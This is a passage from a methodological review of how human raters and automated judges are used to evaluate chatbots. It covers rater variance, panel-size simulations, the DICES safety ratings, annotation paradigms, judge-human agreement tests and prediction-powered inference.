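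Training can offset some of this by reducing the variances themselves. It cannot change V(items), which is a property of the chatbots and the questions. It can reduce V(rest) by preventing slips, but halving V(rest) would lower the standard error for three raters only from 0.187 to 0.184. Training can help most by reducing V(raters). If a rule about apologies cut V(raters) from 0.09 to 0.03, three raters with 200 questions would have a standard error of 0.12, lower than that of ten untrained raters with 60 questions.

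Whether training is worth the money then depends on how much it reduces V(raters). With $900, a team could hire about 11 untrained raters for 80 questions each and get a standard error of 0.13. Training at $100 per person only beats that if it cuts V(raters) from 0.09 to below 0.04. The training experiments described earlier measured agreement or accuracy, not this variance, so it is unclear how often training reduces it that much. A low V(raters) also doesn't rule out a misreading that all the raters share.

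### Resampling ratings from large panels

A team can't estimate V(raters) well from three people, so researchers who study panel size need data in which many people judged the same items. Such data are scarce. Korn and Welty (2026) report in *Building better AI benchmarks* that most researchers settle for one to five raters per item.

A handful of raters can be reasonable for scoring a single item. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) compared average scores from two sets of people who rated word pairs for the WordSim benchmark. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.574 with one rater per set and 0.940 with 13. The usual formula for the reliability of averages gives about 0.80 with three raters and 0.87 with five, so most of the gain comes from the first few raters. These figures measure how repeatable each item's score is, but comparing models has different requirements.

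In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied those needs with three data sets. DICES contains 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. Toxicity contains 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people rated in batches of 20, with the same few people rating every comment in a batch. D3code contains 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness.

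The researchers wanted to know how many human judgments it takes to tell which of two models labels such items more like people do. Their simulation draws a reference panel's labels from the real ratings. It then draws a second set of ratings for the same items and uses them as the output of model A, which is therefore as good as a model can be. It makes model B's output the same way, but changes a fraction of the labels at random (30% in the main results). For comparison, it also mixes the two models' labels so that no real difference between them remains. It repeats all this 1,000 times and checks how often the mixed labels produce a difference as large as the one between A and B.

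They used three schemes for drawing the ratings:

- Under the whole-panel scheme, the program draws items and raters separately and uses the same raters for every item. An unusually lenient person is then lenient throughout. This requires data like DICES, where everyone rated everything.
- Under the item-by-item scheme, it draws raters afresh for each item from those who rated it. Nothing connects a person's ratings of different items, so the scheme ignores the fact that raters repeat.
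- Under the batch scheme, it draws whole batches, then items and raters within each batch. This suits Toxicity.

The table gives the smallest number of judgments (N × K) at which the p-value fell below 0.05, with the best K in brackets. Accuracy here is the share of items on which a model's most common label matches the panel's. Mean absolute error compares the share of each label, so it distinguishes a 70–30 split from a 90–10 split. Wins is the number of items on which one model comes closer to the panel than the other. F1 and precision also use majority labels, while KL divergence uses the shares.

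| Measure | DICES, whole panel | Toxicity, item by item | Toxicity, batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| F1 | 2,500 (40) | 500 (1) | 1,000 (1) |
| Precision | Not reached | 1,000 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 (100) | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Wins | 1,000 (100) | 500 (4) | 2,500 (4) |
| KL divergence | 2,500 (100) | 500 (1) | 2,500 (40) |

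On Toxicity, accounting for repeated raters raised the required budget fivefold for accuracy, wins and KL divergence, and twofold for F1 and mean absolute error. A team that planned with the item-by-item scheme would collect 500 judgments, which is far too few. The fivefold increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold, because the researchers tried only nine budgets, with none between 250 and 500 or between 1,000 and 2,500.

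On DICES, the effect at this size of difference was smaller. Switching from the item-by-item scheme to the whole panel changed the required budget only for precision, although the p-values rose and the best K for mean absolute error went from 40 to 100. The schemes differed more when the program changed only 20% of model B's labels. F1 then needed 5,000 judgments item by item and 50,000 with the whole panel, while accuracy needed 25,000 item by item and more than any simulated budget with the whole panel. Careful evaluation matters most when models are close in quality, so the results at 20% are probably more relevant.

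The best K ranged from 1 to 100, depending mainly on the measure. Measures based on the majority label often did well with few raters, since an extra rating affects them only if it changes the majority. Measures based on the full shares usually needed more. If 70% of people call a comment toxic, a single rater gives a share of either 0% or 100%. Two raters from the same population disagree 42% of the time, so with one rater on each side, even a perfect model appears to be off by 42 percentage points on average. With 100 raters on each side, the average error falls to about 5 points. Averaging over many items doesn't remove this error, because the measure ignores the direction of each difference.

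This also explains why a large K can be best in the simulations even when raters don't repeat, whereas K = 1 would then be best under the variance formula. That formula applies to a plain average of score differences, such as the rail company's.

There is some reason to doubt the recommended values of K, however. K = 100 was the highest value tested, so the best value may be higher. The Toxicity comments had only about five raters each, so a panel of 20 or 40 counts the same five people several times. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its p-values behaved much like those for Toxicity, and they suggest that the small number of raters explains the similarity. The item-by-item result for precision on DICES used 50,000 conversations with one rater each, but the dataset has only 350 conversations, so each appeared about 143 times. The researchers acknowledge that drawing repeatedly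 from a small pool is a poor substitute for collecting more ratings. They also describe DICES as having 123 raters, which suggests that they kept 19 people whom its creators had dropped for poor work.

### Earlier simulations by the same group

Two earlier studies addressed the same question without tracking who gave which rating. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated numerical scores and found that with 1,000 items, a comparison by mean absolute error needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 judgments, which few projects can afford. For a fixed number of judgments, fewer items with as many as 100 raters each could work better. The wins measure gained more from extra items. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every response as if it came from a separate person, which corresponds to the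 last row of the first table, so their budgets are probably too low for an ordinary panel.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, did the same for categories such as "safe" and "unsafe", using five data sets. The title refers to the choice between many items (the forest) and many raters per item (the trees). Their results were more encouraging, because on every data set at least one measure could separate the two simulated models with 1,000 judgments or fewer, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty, who worked on the study, advise adding items to match the majority vote and adding raters to capture the range of opinion.

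The details are less settled than this advice suggests. With 1,000 judgments on Toxicity, the measure based on label shares gave the lowest p-value with 120 raters per item but the narrowest confidence interval with five, so the best panel size depends on whether a team plans to report a test or an interval. For accuracy on DICES, *Forest vs Tree* recommends 1,000 judgments with one rater per conversation, while the later study recommends 5,000 with 40. Tracking raters can't explain the difference, because the later study's item-by-item scheme also gave 5,000 and 40. The two simulators must produce different data, and nobody has checked which is more realistic. *Forest vs Tree* says that a test with newly collected ratings was beyond its budget.

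All three studies also rely on an artificial pair of models. Model A copies people perfectly, and model B is model A with random noise. Real models make systematic mistakes, such as missing sarcasm or flagging every mention of religion, and these cluster in certain items. If two models differ mostly on a few kinds of item, a team needs more items to detect the difference than the simulations suggest. Randomly changing 30% of the responses also puts model B at a large disadvantage.

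Finally, the studies measure how well a model's labels match people's, which suits a safety filter or an automated judge, whereas the rail company wants to know which chatbot's answers people rate higher. Homan and colleagues explain that their method could handle that question by dropping the reference labels and simulating the ratings each model receives, but their experiments don't include this. The main lesson for the company, which also follows from the variance formula, is that the number of people matters as well as the number of judgments. The company shouldn't copy a K from these tables, but it could have eight or ten people rate the same pilot questions, estimate the three variances and calculate its own.

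### Who finds a conversation unsafe

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) treated differences of opinion about safety as part of what an evaluation should record, rather than as a nuisance to average out. They collected conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. For the set of 350 conversations, they recruited American raters in roughly balanced groups by age, gender and ethnicity, and every rater answered 16 questions about every conversation. A conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any question about harm, bias, misinformation or similar problems.

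*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyzed these ratings together with others from India and the United States, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. It opens with a conversation in which a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 people who rated this conversation, 61 called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

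With a typical panel of three, the verdict would have depended heavily on who the raters were. Three people chosen at random from the White group would reach a majority for "unsafe" about 30% of the time, and three from the Black group about 78% of the time. A majority vote also hides why the raters disagreed. The minority who see nothing wrong may not have recognized the reference, and a company would want to know that a particular group of its users is likely to be offended.

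A single conversation is a weak basis for general claims, though. In this one, 67% of the oldest raters said "unsafe", compared with 55% of the youngest, but in the data as a whole younger raters flagged more. In the researchers' final statistical model, ethnicity had no clear effect by itself but mattered in combination with other traits. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. The model has no term for country, so some of the difference may be between India and the United States.

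Raters varied a great deal, whatever their group. In a model without demographic information, raters' general readiness to flag had a standard deviation of about 0.85, almost as large as the 0.89 for differences between conversations. (The paper prints these figures exponentiated, as 2.33 and 2.44.) Adding demographic traits to the model reduced the figure for raters only to 0.81. Recruiting one person from each group would therefore not give a reliable picture of any group. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* recommends large, varied panels and, when money is short, fewer items per rater and more raters per item.

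In DICES, a trust-and-safety specialist also labeled each of the 350 conversations, and five colleagues checked the label. The specialist's label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the specialist said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and only 4% went the other way. We can't tell from the labels alone whether the crowd missed policy breaches that specialists are trained to see or the specialists worried about things that ordinary users don't mind.

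### When disagreement is information

A team can learn something about the outputs from disagreement between raters when it comes from stable differences in what they value or know. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes such a case, in which three experts rated AI responses on mental health and the intraclass correlation for a single rater was only 0.269. They disagreed most about the responses with the highest stakes, and the paper attributes this to their different clinical frameworks. If one expert believes that a chatbot should send a distressed person to a crisis line at once and another that it should first keep them talking, their average score represents a policy that neither would defend. Mistakes and fatigue would also have caused disagreement, but it wouldn't have followed the experts' clinical frameworks.

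Averages can hide disagreement even in a large panel. An answer that half of the raters score 1 and half score 5 has the same mean as one that everybody scores 3, but the first may drive away half of the company's customers. Teams that keep the individual ratings can tell the two apart. Pandita and colleagues point out that estimating V(raters) afterwards requires both the individual ratings and an anonymous identifier for each rater. Most public data sets leave out the identifiers.

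One objection to keeping disagreement is that it also keeps mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues concede that they need better ways to separate sincere beliefs from careless work, unclear tasks and poor items. They dropped 19 of their 123 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. In the combined data, one warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often, although the researchers also inspected the answers by hand before excluding anyone. That criterion fits poorly with the project's aim of preserving minority opinions, because it would also flag someone with rare but sincere views.

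### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Much of the argument about disagreement becomes easier once a team decides what it is asking raters to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own opinions, as in a survey. A platform enforcing its own rules needs prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply the single view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

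To illustrate the contrast, the researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question and instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rater personally feels the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
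| The same question, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines greatly reduced disagreement without a meeting, practice round or feedback. This evidence is stronger than that from most of the training experiments because people were randomly assigned to groups of 20. Asking for an objective judgment wasn't enough. People in the third group, who had only a short definition, disagreed as much as those who gave their personal opinion, and about the same posts, which suggests that they fell back on their own views.

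The experiment didn't test whether the second group's labels were better. For descriptive purposes they were worse, because 20 people applying a rulebook don't reveal what they themselves believe. In prescriptive annotation, a low kappa means that raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have gaps, and the team should act on it. In descriptive annotation, kappa measures at most how subjective the task is, and pushing raters to agree would remove the differences in belief that the labels are meant to record.

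Röttger and colleagues consider the usual practice of giving three people a vague definition and taking a majority vote to be the worst of both approaches, because it produces neither a consistent policy nor a usable survey. Each approach also has its own difficulties. A descriptive study may need dozens or hundreds of people from the right population for every item. Prescriptive guidelines take expertise to write and can never cover every case, so raters must use their own judgment where there are gaps.

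### Training raters towards one reading

The case for a single reading is strongest when somebody has the authority to set it. If the rail company requires every refund answer to state a deadline, a rater's opinion that deadlines are fussy has no bearing on whether the answer complies. A common reading also makes V(raters) smaller, so the company needs fewer raters. And when the standard is written down, anyone can read the rule on apologies and object to it, which they can't do with an unwritten preference that three untrained raters happen to share.

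However, training can change the estimate as well as its precision. Suppose 70% of passengers like apologies and rate the new chatbot 0.3 points above the old one, while 30% find them irritating and rate it 0.3 points below. The average gap among passengers is 0.12. If the guidelines tell raters to reward apologies, everyone reports a gap of 0.3, and if they say to ignore apologies, everyone reports 0. Both results have a small standard error and good agreement, but neither matches the passengers' average. Most of the variance that training removed was real disagreement, and the formula treats the trained raters as a sample of people who follow the guidelines rather than a sample of passengers.

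As with screening tests, it matters who writes the rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing a single belief can overlook marginalized people in particular. In the lynching example, people who didn't recognize the reference could have written a guideline that led every rater to call the conversation safe. Having a varied group write the rule lowers this risk, and so does first running a descriptive pilot to find where opinions divide.

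A company can use both approaches in the same evaluation if it keeps the questions separate. A few well-trained raters should judge whether an answer states the correct deadline, because T is worth paying and V(raters) should be close to zero. To find out which answer passengers would rather receive, the company should ask many of them, because they need almost no training, which keeps T close to zero, and V(raters) is part of the finding.

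## Comparisons of automated judges with human annotators

An automated judge could score every answer the rail company's chatbot gives, instead of a sample of 200. The company first has to find out whether the judge's scores mean the same as people's. For a quality such as helpfulness, it can only compare them with human judgments, and people disagree with each other.

### Human agreement as the yardstick

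Suppose the judge matches Ana on 68% of answers. The company can't tell much from that figure until it knows how often Ben matches Ana. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that individual annotators also disagree with the majority label, so even a person would not match it perfectly.

The simple model of independent errors, used earlier for two annotators, also works for a judge. If half of the answers are truly acceptable, an annotator who is right with probability p and a judge who is right with probability q match with probability

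pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If each person is right with probability p = 0.8, two people agree 68% of the time, and a judge who is exactly as accurate agrees with either of them at the same rate. A perfect judge agrees with a person only 80% of the time. Noisy labels also shrink the differences between judges by a factor of 2p − 1, so at p = 0.8 a 10-point difference in accuracy becomes a 6-point difference in agreement. At p = 0.55, two people agree 50.5% of the time and a coin toss agrees with either of them 50% of the time, so agreement rates barely distinguish the coin from a human annotator.

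The judge can also look better than it is if it shares the annotators' errors, or if a team measures the judge's agreement with a majority vote but the annotators' agreement with each other. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. An equally accurate judge agrees with that vote 74% of the time, while two annotators agree with each other 68% of the time, so the judge seems more accurate than the annotators.

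Poor human labels can make a good automated judge look bad. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how relevant documents were to a search, and 46 annotators graded documents without seeing any earlier labels. When the annotators found one document useful and another not, the model scored the useful one higher 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the benchmarks' own labels (50% is chance). Testing the model against those labels would have counted many of their errors as the model's.

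*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) compared two judges with 320 human labels, and each judge matched about 82% of them. Both judges did worst on the outcome of a disputed claim. The two human annotators also agreed least on that question, so a low score there may be due to the question as much as to the judge.

### Expert comparisons in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's, both unlabelled, and picked the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The main results use nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, so evaluating one model took about a full-time working year of grading.

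OpenAI researchers built an automated grader from GPT-5 to compare a model's work with a human's. They scored a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's as 0. Agreement on a comparison was 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Average agreement was 71% between experts and 66% between experts and the automated grader.

The five-point gap probably understates the difference in quality. If we ignore ties and the simple model above holds, these figures fit experts who are right 82% of the time and a grader that is right 74% of the time. Even a perfect grader would agree with the experts only 82% of the time.

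The measure also inflates scores for ties. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, and would score 66% if the experts called 32% of comparisons ties. A chance-corrected coefficient would help. Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both handle ordered scores, although Patwardhan and colleagues cite the ordering as a reason to consider kappa and alpha less suitable.

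The grader's agreement with experts varied by model. It agreed with them less on the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favor their own outputs. Agreement was highest for weak models, both between experts and with the grader, because weak models' work was easier to tell from a professional's. A judge that a team has checked on last year's chatbot may therefore do worse on this year's. The researchers still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

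### Splitting a judgment into criteria

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, reported far higher agreement a year later, also on professional work. An expert wrote each task and about 71 pass/fail criteria for it, each stating an expected value or property. Three experts and a judge built on GPT-6 Luna then applied the criteria to one model output for each of 50 tasks. The experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of criteria and with the judge on 96.2%. Chance agreement was about 58%, and kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.91.

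The refund replies show why such lists raise agreement. Ana may prefer a friendly reply without a deadline and Ben a curt one with a deadline, even though they agree on the facts about both. If they are asked separately whether each reply apologizes and whether it states a deadline, they will give the same four answers. They disagree about how much each quality should count, and a weighted list sets that before they start. The criteria in *MKA* also supply the correct value, so graders mostly have to compare the response with it.

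Whoever writes the list still has to make the difficult judgment. In *MKA*, one expert wrote each list and a second reviewed the task, so the 99.8% figure measures how consistently people apply a list, not whether two experts would write the same one. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) built a tougher check into their benchmark of business-school cases. Three annotators wrote their own criteria and graded answers before they saw the automatic criteria or scores.

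The comparison with *GDPval* isn't controlled either, because the judge was newer and the tasks were different. Singh and colleagues also limited the human study to important criteria and trimmed redundant ones that strong outputs passed.

A list of criteria can miss problems its writer didn't think of. Suppose the rail company checks that a reply confirms the refund, states the deadline and links to the form. A reply that does all three but also invents a rule about posting the ticket back gets full marks. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their grading does not look for false or irrelevant statements outside the criteria. Results also depend on how a team combines the criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 88% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 50% of the questions.

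Even a low error rate on each criterion also adds up across a task. The *MKA* judge disagreed with the experts' majority on 3.8% of criteria. If errors were independent and equally common on all 71 criteria, only about 6% of tasks would have none, so an all-or-nothing score would be unreliable. Singh and colleagues avoid such a score partly for this reason.

The judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed, but failed only 2.1% of those they had passed. Weaker models gain more from the wrong passes because they fail more criteria. At these rates, models that truly satisfy 60% and 80% of the criteria would score 61.6% and 79.7%, which shrinks the difference between them by 9%.

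Yes/no criteria also leave many outputs tied. To address this, Schmidt and colleagues had their model rank the documents within each search against each other, then used five criteria to put all the searches on one scale. The correlation between a search's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.54 to 0.80. A company comparing two good chatbots could similarly combine criteria with direct comparisons.

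### Choosing between research proposals

Some judgments have no correct answer that an expert could write into a criterion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who worked alone at first, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

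The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference is the reference label. Scores from researchers outside the discussion matched the label an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the other models' agreement rates were within the range of chance.

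The 77% is uncertain. It comes from 85 pairs, and for many of them the researchers had to combine one person's score for the first proposal with another's for the second. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the 17-point gap between people and the best model could plausibly be from 4 to 30. People might also have done better with more time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that reading and discussion came to about 10 minutes per proposal.

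The results before and after discussion are more interesting for anyone who calibrates annotators. This table shows how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other discussion pair:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

According to Baig and colleagues, discussion and confidence filtering together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Discussion alone did not raise it. Discussion may have done more to teach researchers which of their judgments to trust than to improve those judgments, though the 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons.

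Models also had trouble following the guidelines. Each proposal answered a question, and models often focused on how well it did so, even though they saw the same guidelines as the researchers, which instructed them not to. Fable 5 matched the label on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same runs, it matched the label on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Example preferences helped some models and not others, and models often drew crude lessons from them, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

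General ability evidently doesn't guarantee agreement with a particular group of experts. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

### The effect of the grading scale

Agreement also depends on the rating scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items three times, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions, so they could in principle express the same opinion on every scale.

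| Scale | Agreement between human and model averages (ICC) | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale did best overall. However, 0–10 gave the highest agreement on open-ended questions from the benchmark MT-Bench (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5), and 0–100 did when the task was rating the similarity of two sentences. Each of these two results is based on 25 items, so a team shouldn't use them to choose a scale without running its own pilot.

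The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the human average ranged from 0.596 for the weakest model to 0.816 for the strongest. The six male annotators agreed less with each other on the 0–10 scale (0.836) than on the 0–5 scale (0.904), and their agreement with the models fell by a similar amount. Inconsistency among annotators may therefore explain part of a judge's apparent weakness on one scale.

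### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A team that wants to replace annotators with a model needs a decision rule as well as an agreement figure. Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror published such a rule in 2025, called the alternative annotator test. It sets each annotator aside in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that annotator does. The same people have to label every item, and at least three are needed so that each can be compared with a group.

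That requirement rules out most crowd work, in which people come and go. AltRA-Test, by Omar and colleagues, who include all three authors of the earlier test, needs at least three human labels per item but not from the same people. A computer repeats these steps several hundred times:

1. Draw a random set of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
2. Calculate agreement among the human labels, usually as Krippendorff's alpha. Call it R.
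3. Replace one random label per item with the model's and calculate agreement again. Call it M.
4. Record M − R + 0.1 × (1 − R).

The model passes if the recorded value is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions. The last term is the loss of agreement the test allows, which is a tenth of the existing disagreement. If R is 0.70, agreement may fall by 0.03, and if R is 0.25, it may fall by 0.075. Training annotators therefore makes the test stricter, because better agreement between them reduces the allowed loss.

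In simulations with known right answers, models that were more accurate than the annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while less accurate models passed less than 5% of the time. Omar and colleagues conclude that about 100 items are often enough. Yes/no labels need more, and a team that can afford 200 items is less likely to reject a model wrongly. At three labels per item, 100 to 200 items require 300 to 600 human judgments. Omar and colleagues also recommend human agreement of at least 0.2, because a model that answered at random began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1.

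On real data, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set (35%). Counting each model's best result from up to five kinds of prompt raised this to 47%, but trying several prompts also gives a poor judge more chances to pass by luck. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. Every model passed on one data set and none passed on four others, including one on loneliness where people agreed at 0.90 but the best mixed panel reached only 0.61.

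A check of the test on photographs with known labels was reassuring. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Whether a model passes depends on the people in the panel. The crowd workers who scored summaries consistently but were of little use for ranking systems would make a poor standard, and a model could pass by reproducing their mistakes. A pass can also hide disagreement between groups. On the DICES conversations, four models passed when panels came from the whole pool, but three of them failed among Latinx raters and only one passed within every demographic group. For opinion surveys, Omar and colleagues suggest a version of the test that also fails a model if it makes a panel agree too much.

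### Correcting automated scores with a human sample

A judge doesn't need to pass as a replacement to be useful. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023, a method that uses a small human sample to correct a large set of automated scores. The judge scores all N answers, and trained annotators score a random n of them. If f is the judge's score and y the human score, the corrected average is

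average of f over all N answers + average of (y − f) over the n answers that people scored

The second term estimates how far the judge is off on average. When N is much larger than n, the standard error is approximately

√(V(f)/N + V(y − f)/n)

Suppose the rail company's judge accepts 86% of 10,000 answers. Annotators then judge 200 of those answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, since suggestions can sway them:

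| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 152 | 18 | 170 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The judge accepts 85% of these answers and people accept 78%, so the correction is −7 points and the corrected estimate is 86 − 7 = 79%. The variance of y − f is 22/200 − 0.07² = 0.105, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval of about 74.5% to 83.5%.

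The judge's own estimate of 86% is wrong, even though its margin of error is only 0.7 points. The 200 human judgments alone give 78% with a margin of 5.7 points, compared with 4.5 for the corrected estimate. To match the corrected estimate's precision without the judge, the company would need about 319 human judgments instead of 200.

The number of human judgments saved depends on how closely the judge agrees with people on individual answers. A poor judge can make the estimate less precise, because the correction adds more noise than the judge's scores remove. Multiplying f in both terms by a weight chosen from the data fixes this by giving a weak judge little influence. The next table shows how many human judgments with a judge are as informative as 100 without one, assuming that people accept half of the answers, that the judge's two kinds of error are equally common and that N is very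 large.

| Judge matches people | Basic correction | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 136 | 90 |
| 80% | 80 | 64 |
| 90% | 40 | 36 |
| 96% | 16 | 15 |

An automated judge that matches human annotators on 66% of yes/no verdicts would save at most 10% of the human work, while one that matches them on 96% would save about 85%.

Small samples are a particular problem for rankings, because every model needs its own correction. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, used a strict automatic rule to decide whether an agent's action was equivalent to the expected one. Under this rule, the models' success rates had a rank correlation of −0.76 with how often they chose to act in a separate test. Two reviewers then checked 14 to 18 actions per model. Correcting the rates with the reviewers' labels changed the correlation to −0.24 (interval −0.52 to 0.04)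 and left the rates too imprecise to rank the models. With 16 human judgments, the rail company's margin would be about 16 points.

The correction also reproduces the annotators' errors, because it estimates what the trained panel would have said about all 10,000 answers. Its standard error leaves out the uncertainty from having only a few annotators. The sample must also be random. If the company sends only doubtful cases to people, it must reweight them, or the correction will reflect errors the judge makes mostly on hard answers.

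### What remains of the human cost

With a judge that costs j per answer, the earlier cost formula becomes

total cost = G + A × T + n × K × J + N × j + S

An automated judge reduces the number of human judgments needed, but the annotators still need guidelines, training and supervision. In the example, the judge saves 119 human judgments. Badawi and colleagues paid $1.33 per judgment in their main evaluation, so at their rate the saving is about $160, compared with the $4,000 they spent on preparation. In *GDPval*, a professional's first review of a piece of work took 109 minutes, worth about $86. At that price the same saving would be about $10,200, but only with a judge that follows the experts' judgments much more closely than the one in *GDPval* did.

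Writing explicit criteria takes expert time. Experts spent three to eight hours on each *MKA* task, including its files, a model solution and the criteria. That is 600 to 1,600 hours for all 200 tasks, not counting the second expert's review. A team can reuse this work for every new model. The comparison with human annotators is harder to reuse, because a judge's errors can change with the model it grades. Each new chatbot therefore needs a fresh sample of annotations from people who still apply the guidelines in the same way.

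## Surveys of published practice and attempts to repeat evaluations

The projects described so far published unusually detailed accounts of how they trained annotators, so they are a poor guide to ordinary practice. Surveys of published papers give a better picture of what most teams do, or at least what they report. Other researchers have repeated earlier evaluations with new annotators to see whether the results depended on who did the judging.

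### What papers report about their annotators

Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. They used votes from three language models to select papers that described generating longer text and having people judge it, which left 1,891. They then drew 356 of these, all from 2024 and 2025, and checked them by hand. Only 284 qualified, so the true number of qualifying papers among the 1,891 is probably closer to 1,500.

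They checked each of the 284 papers against 20 items that a reader would need in order to repeat or interpret the evaluation. Not every item applies to every study, but they expected most papers to report 15 or 16. The median paper reported seven, and only five papers reported more than 13. The table shows some of the items.

| Item | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that annotators judged | 98% |
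| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Guidelines or task introduction | 52% |
| Reason for choosing those qualities | 52% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Procedure to ensure quality, such as training or a pilot | 22% |
| Number of items used to measure agreement | 17% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| Calculation of statistical power | 0% |

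The 22% is the best available figure for calibration, but it is probably too high because it also includes teams that did no training and instead kept only the items all annotators agreed on, or had somebody check the finished work.

Of the papers with more than one annotator, 51% reported inter-annotator agreement. Far fewer stated how many items they used to calculate it, so readers usually can't tell how precise the figure is. Agreement also proves little by itself.

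The median evaluation had three annotators and 170 items. Suppose those items are comparisons between two models, with one majority verdict each and no ties. The standard error of the win rate is then about 3.8 percentage points, and the evaluation has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the better model's true win rate is about 61%. Detecting a true win rate of 55% would take about 780 comparisons. These estimates are optimistic because they ignore the uncertainty from having only three annotators. A team could do this calculation in a few minutes before choosing the number of items and annotators, but none of the 284 papers reported doing so.

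The survey's coders gave a single line about the guidelines the same credit as a complete manual. They looked only at the first human evaluation in each paper, so they gave no credit for training described for a second one.

### How the survey trained its own coders

Mei and colleagues trained people to read the papers consistently, much as those projects in their survey that trained annotators had done. Two of the authors first tested draft questions in four rounds of five papers, discussing their disagreements and revising the wording each time. They then spent three weeks training an undergraduate and two master's students. After an introductory meeting, the students coded ten papers alone. The lead authors compared the students' answers with their own, discussed the differences with each student and clarified ambiguous questions. The students then coded five more papers.

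The paper gives two different accounts of how well this worked. One is in Section 4.2, which describes the method, and the other is in Section 6, in a sample passage recommended as a model for other researchers. Both refer to the same five papers, with 155 answers per person.

| Type of question | Section 4.2 | Sample passage in Section 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 81% agreement, kappa 0.51 | 73% agreement, kappa 0.54 |
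| Multiple choice, one answer | 69% agreement, kappa 0.52 | Kappa 0.25 to 0.3 for all multiple choice |
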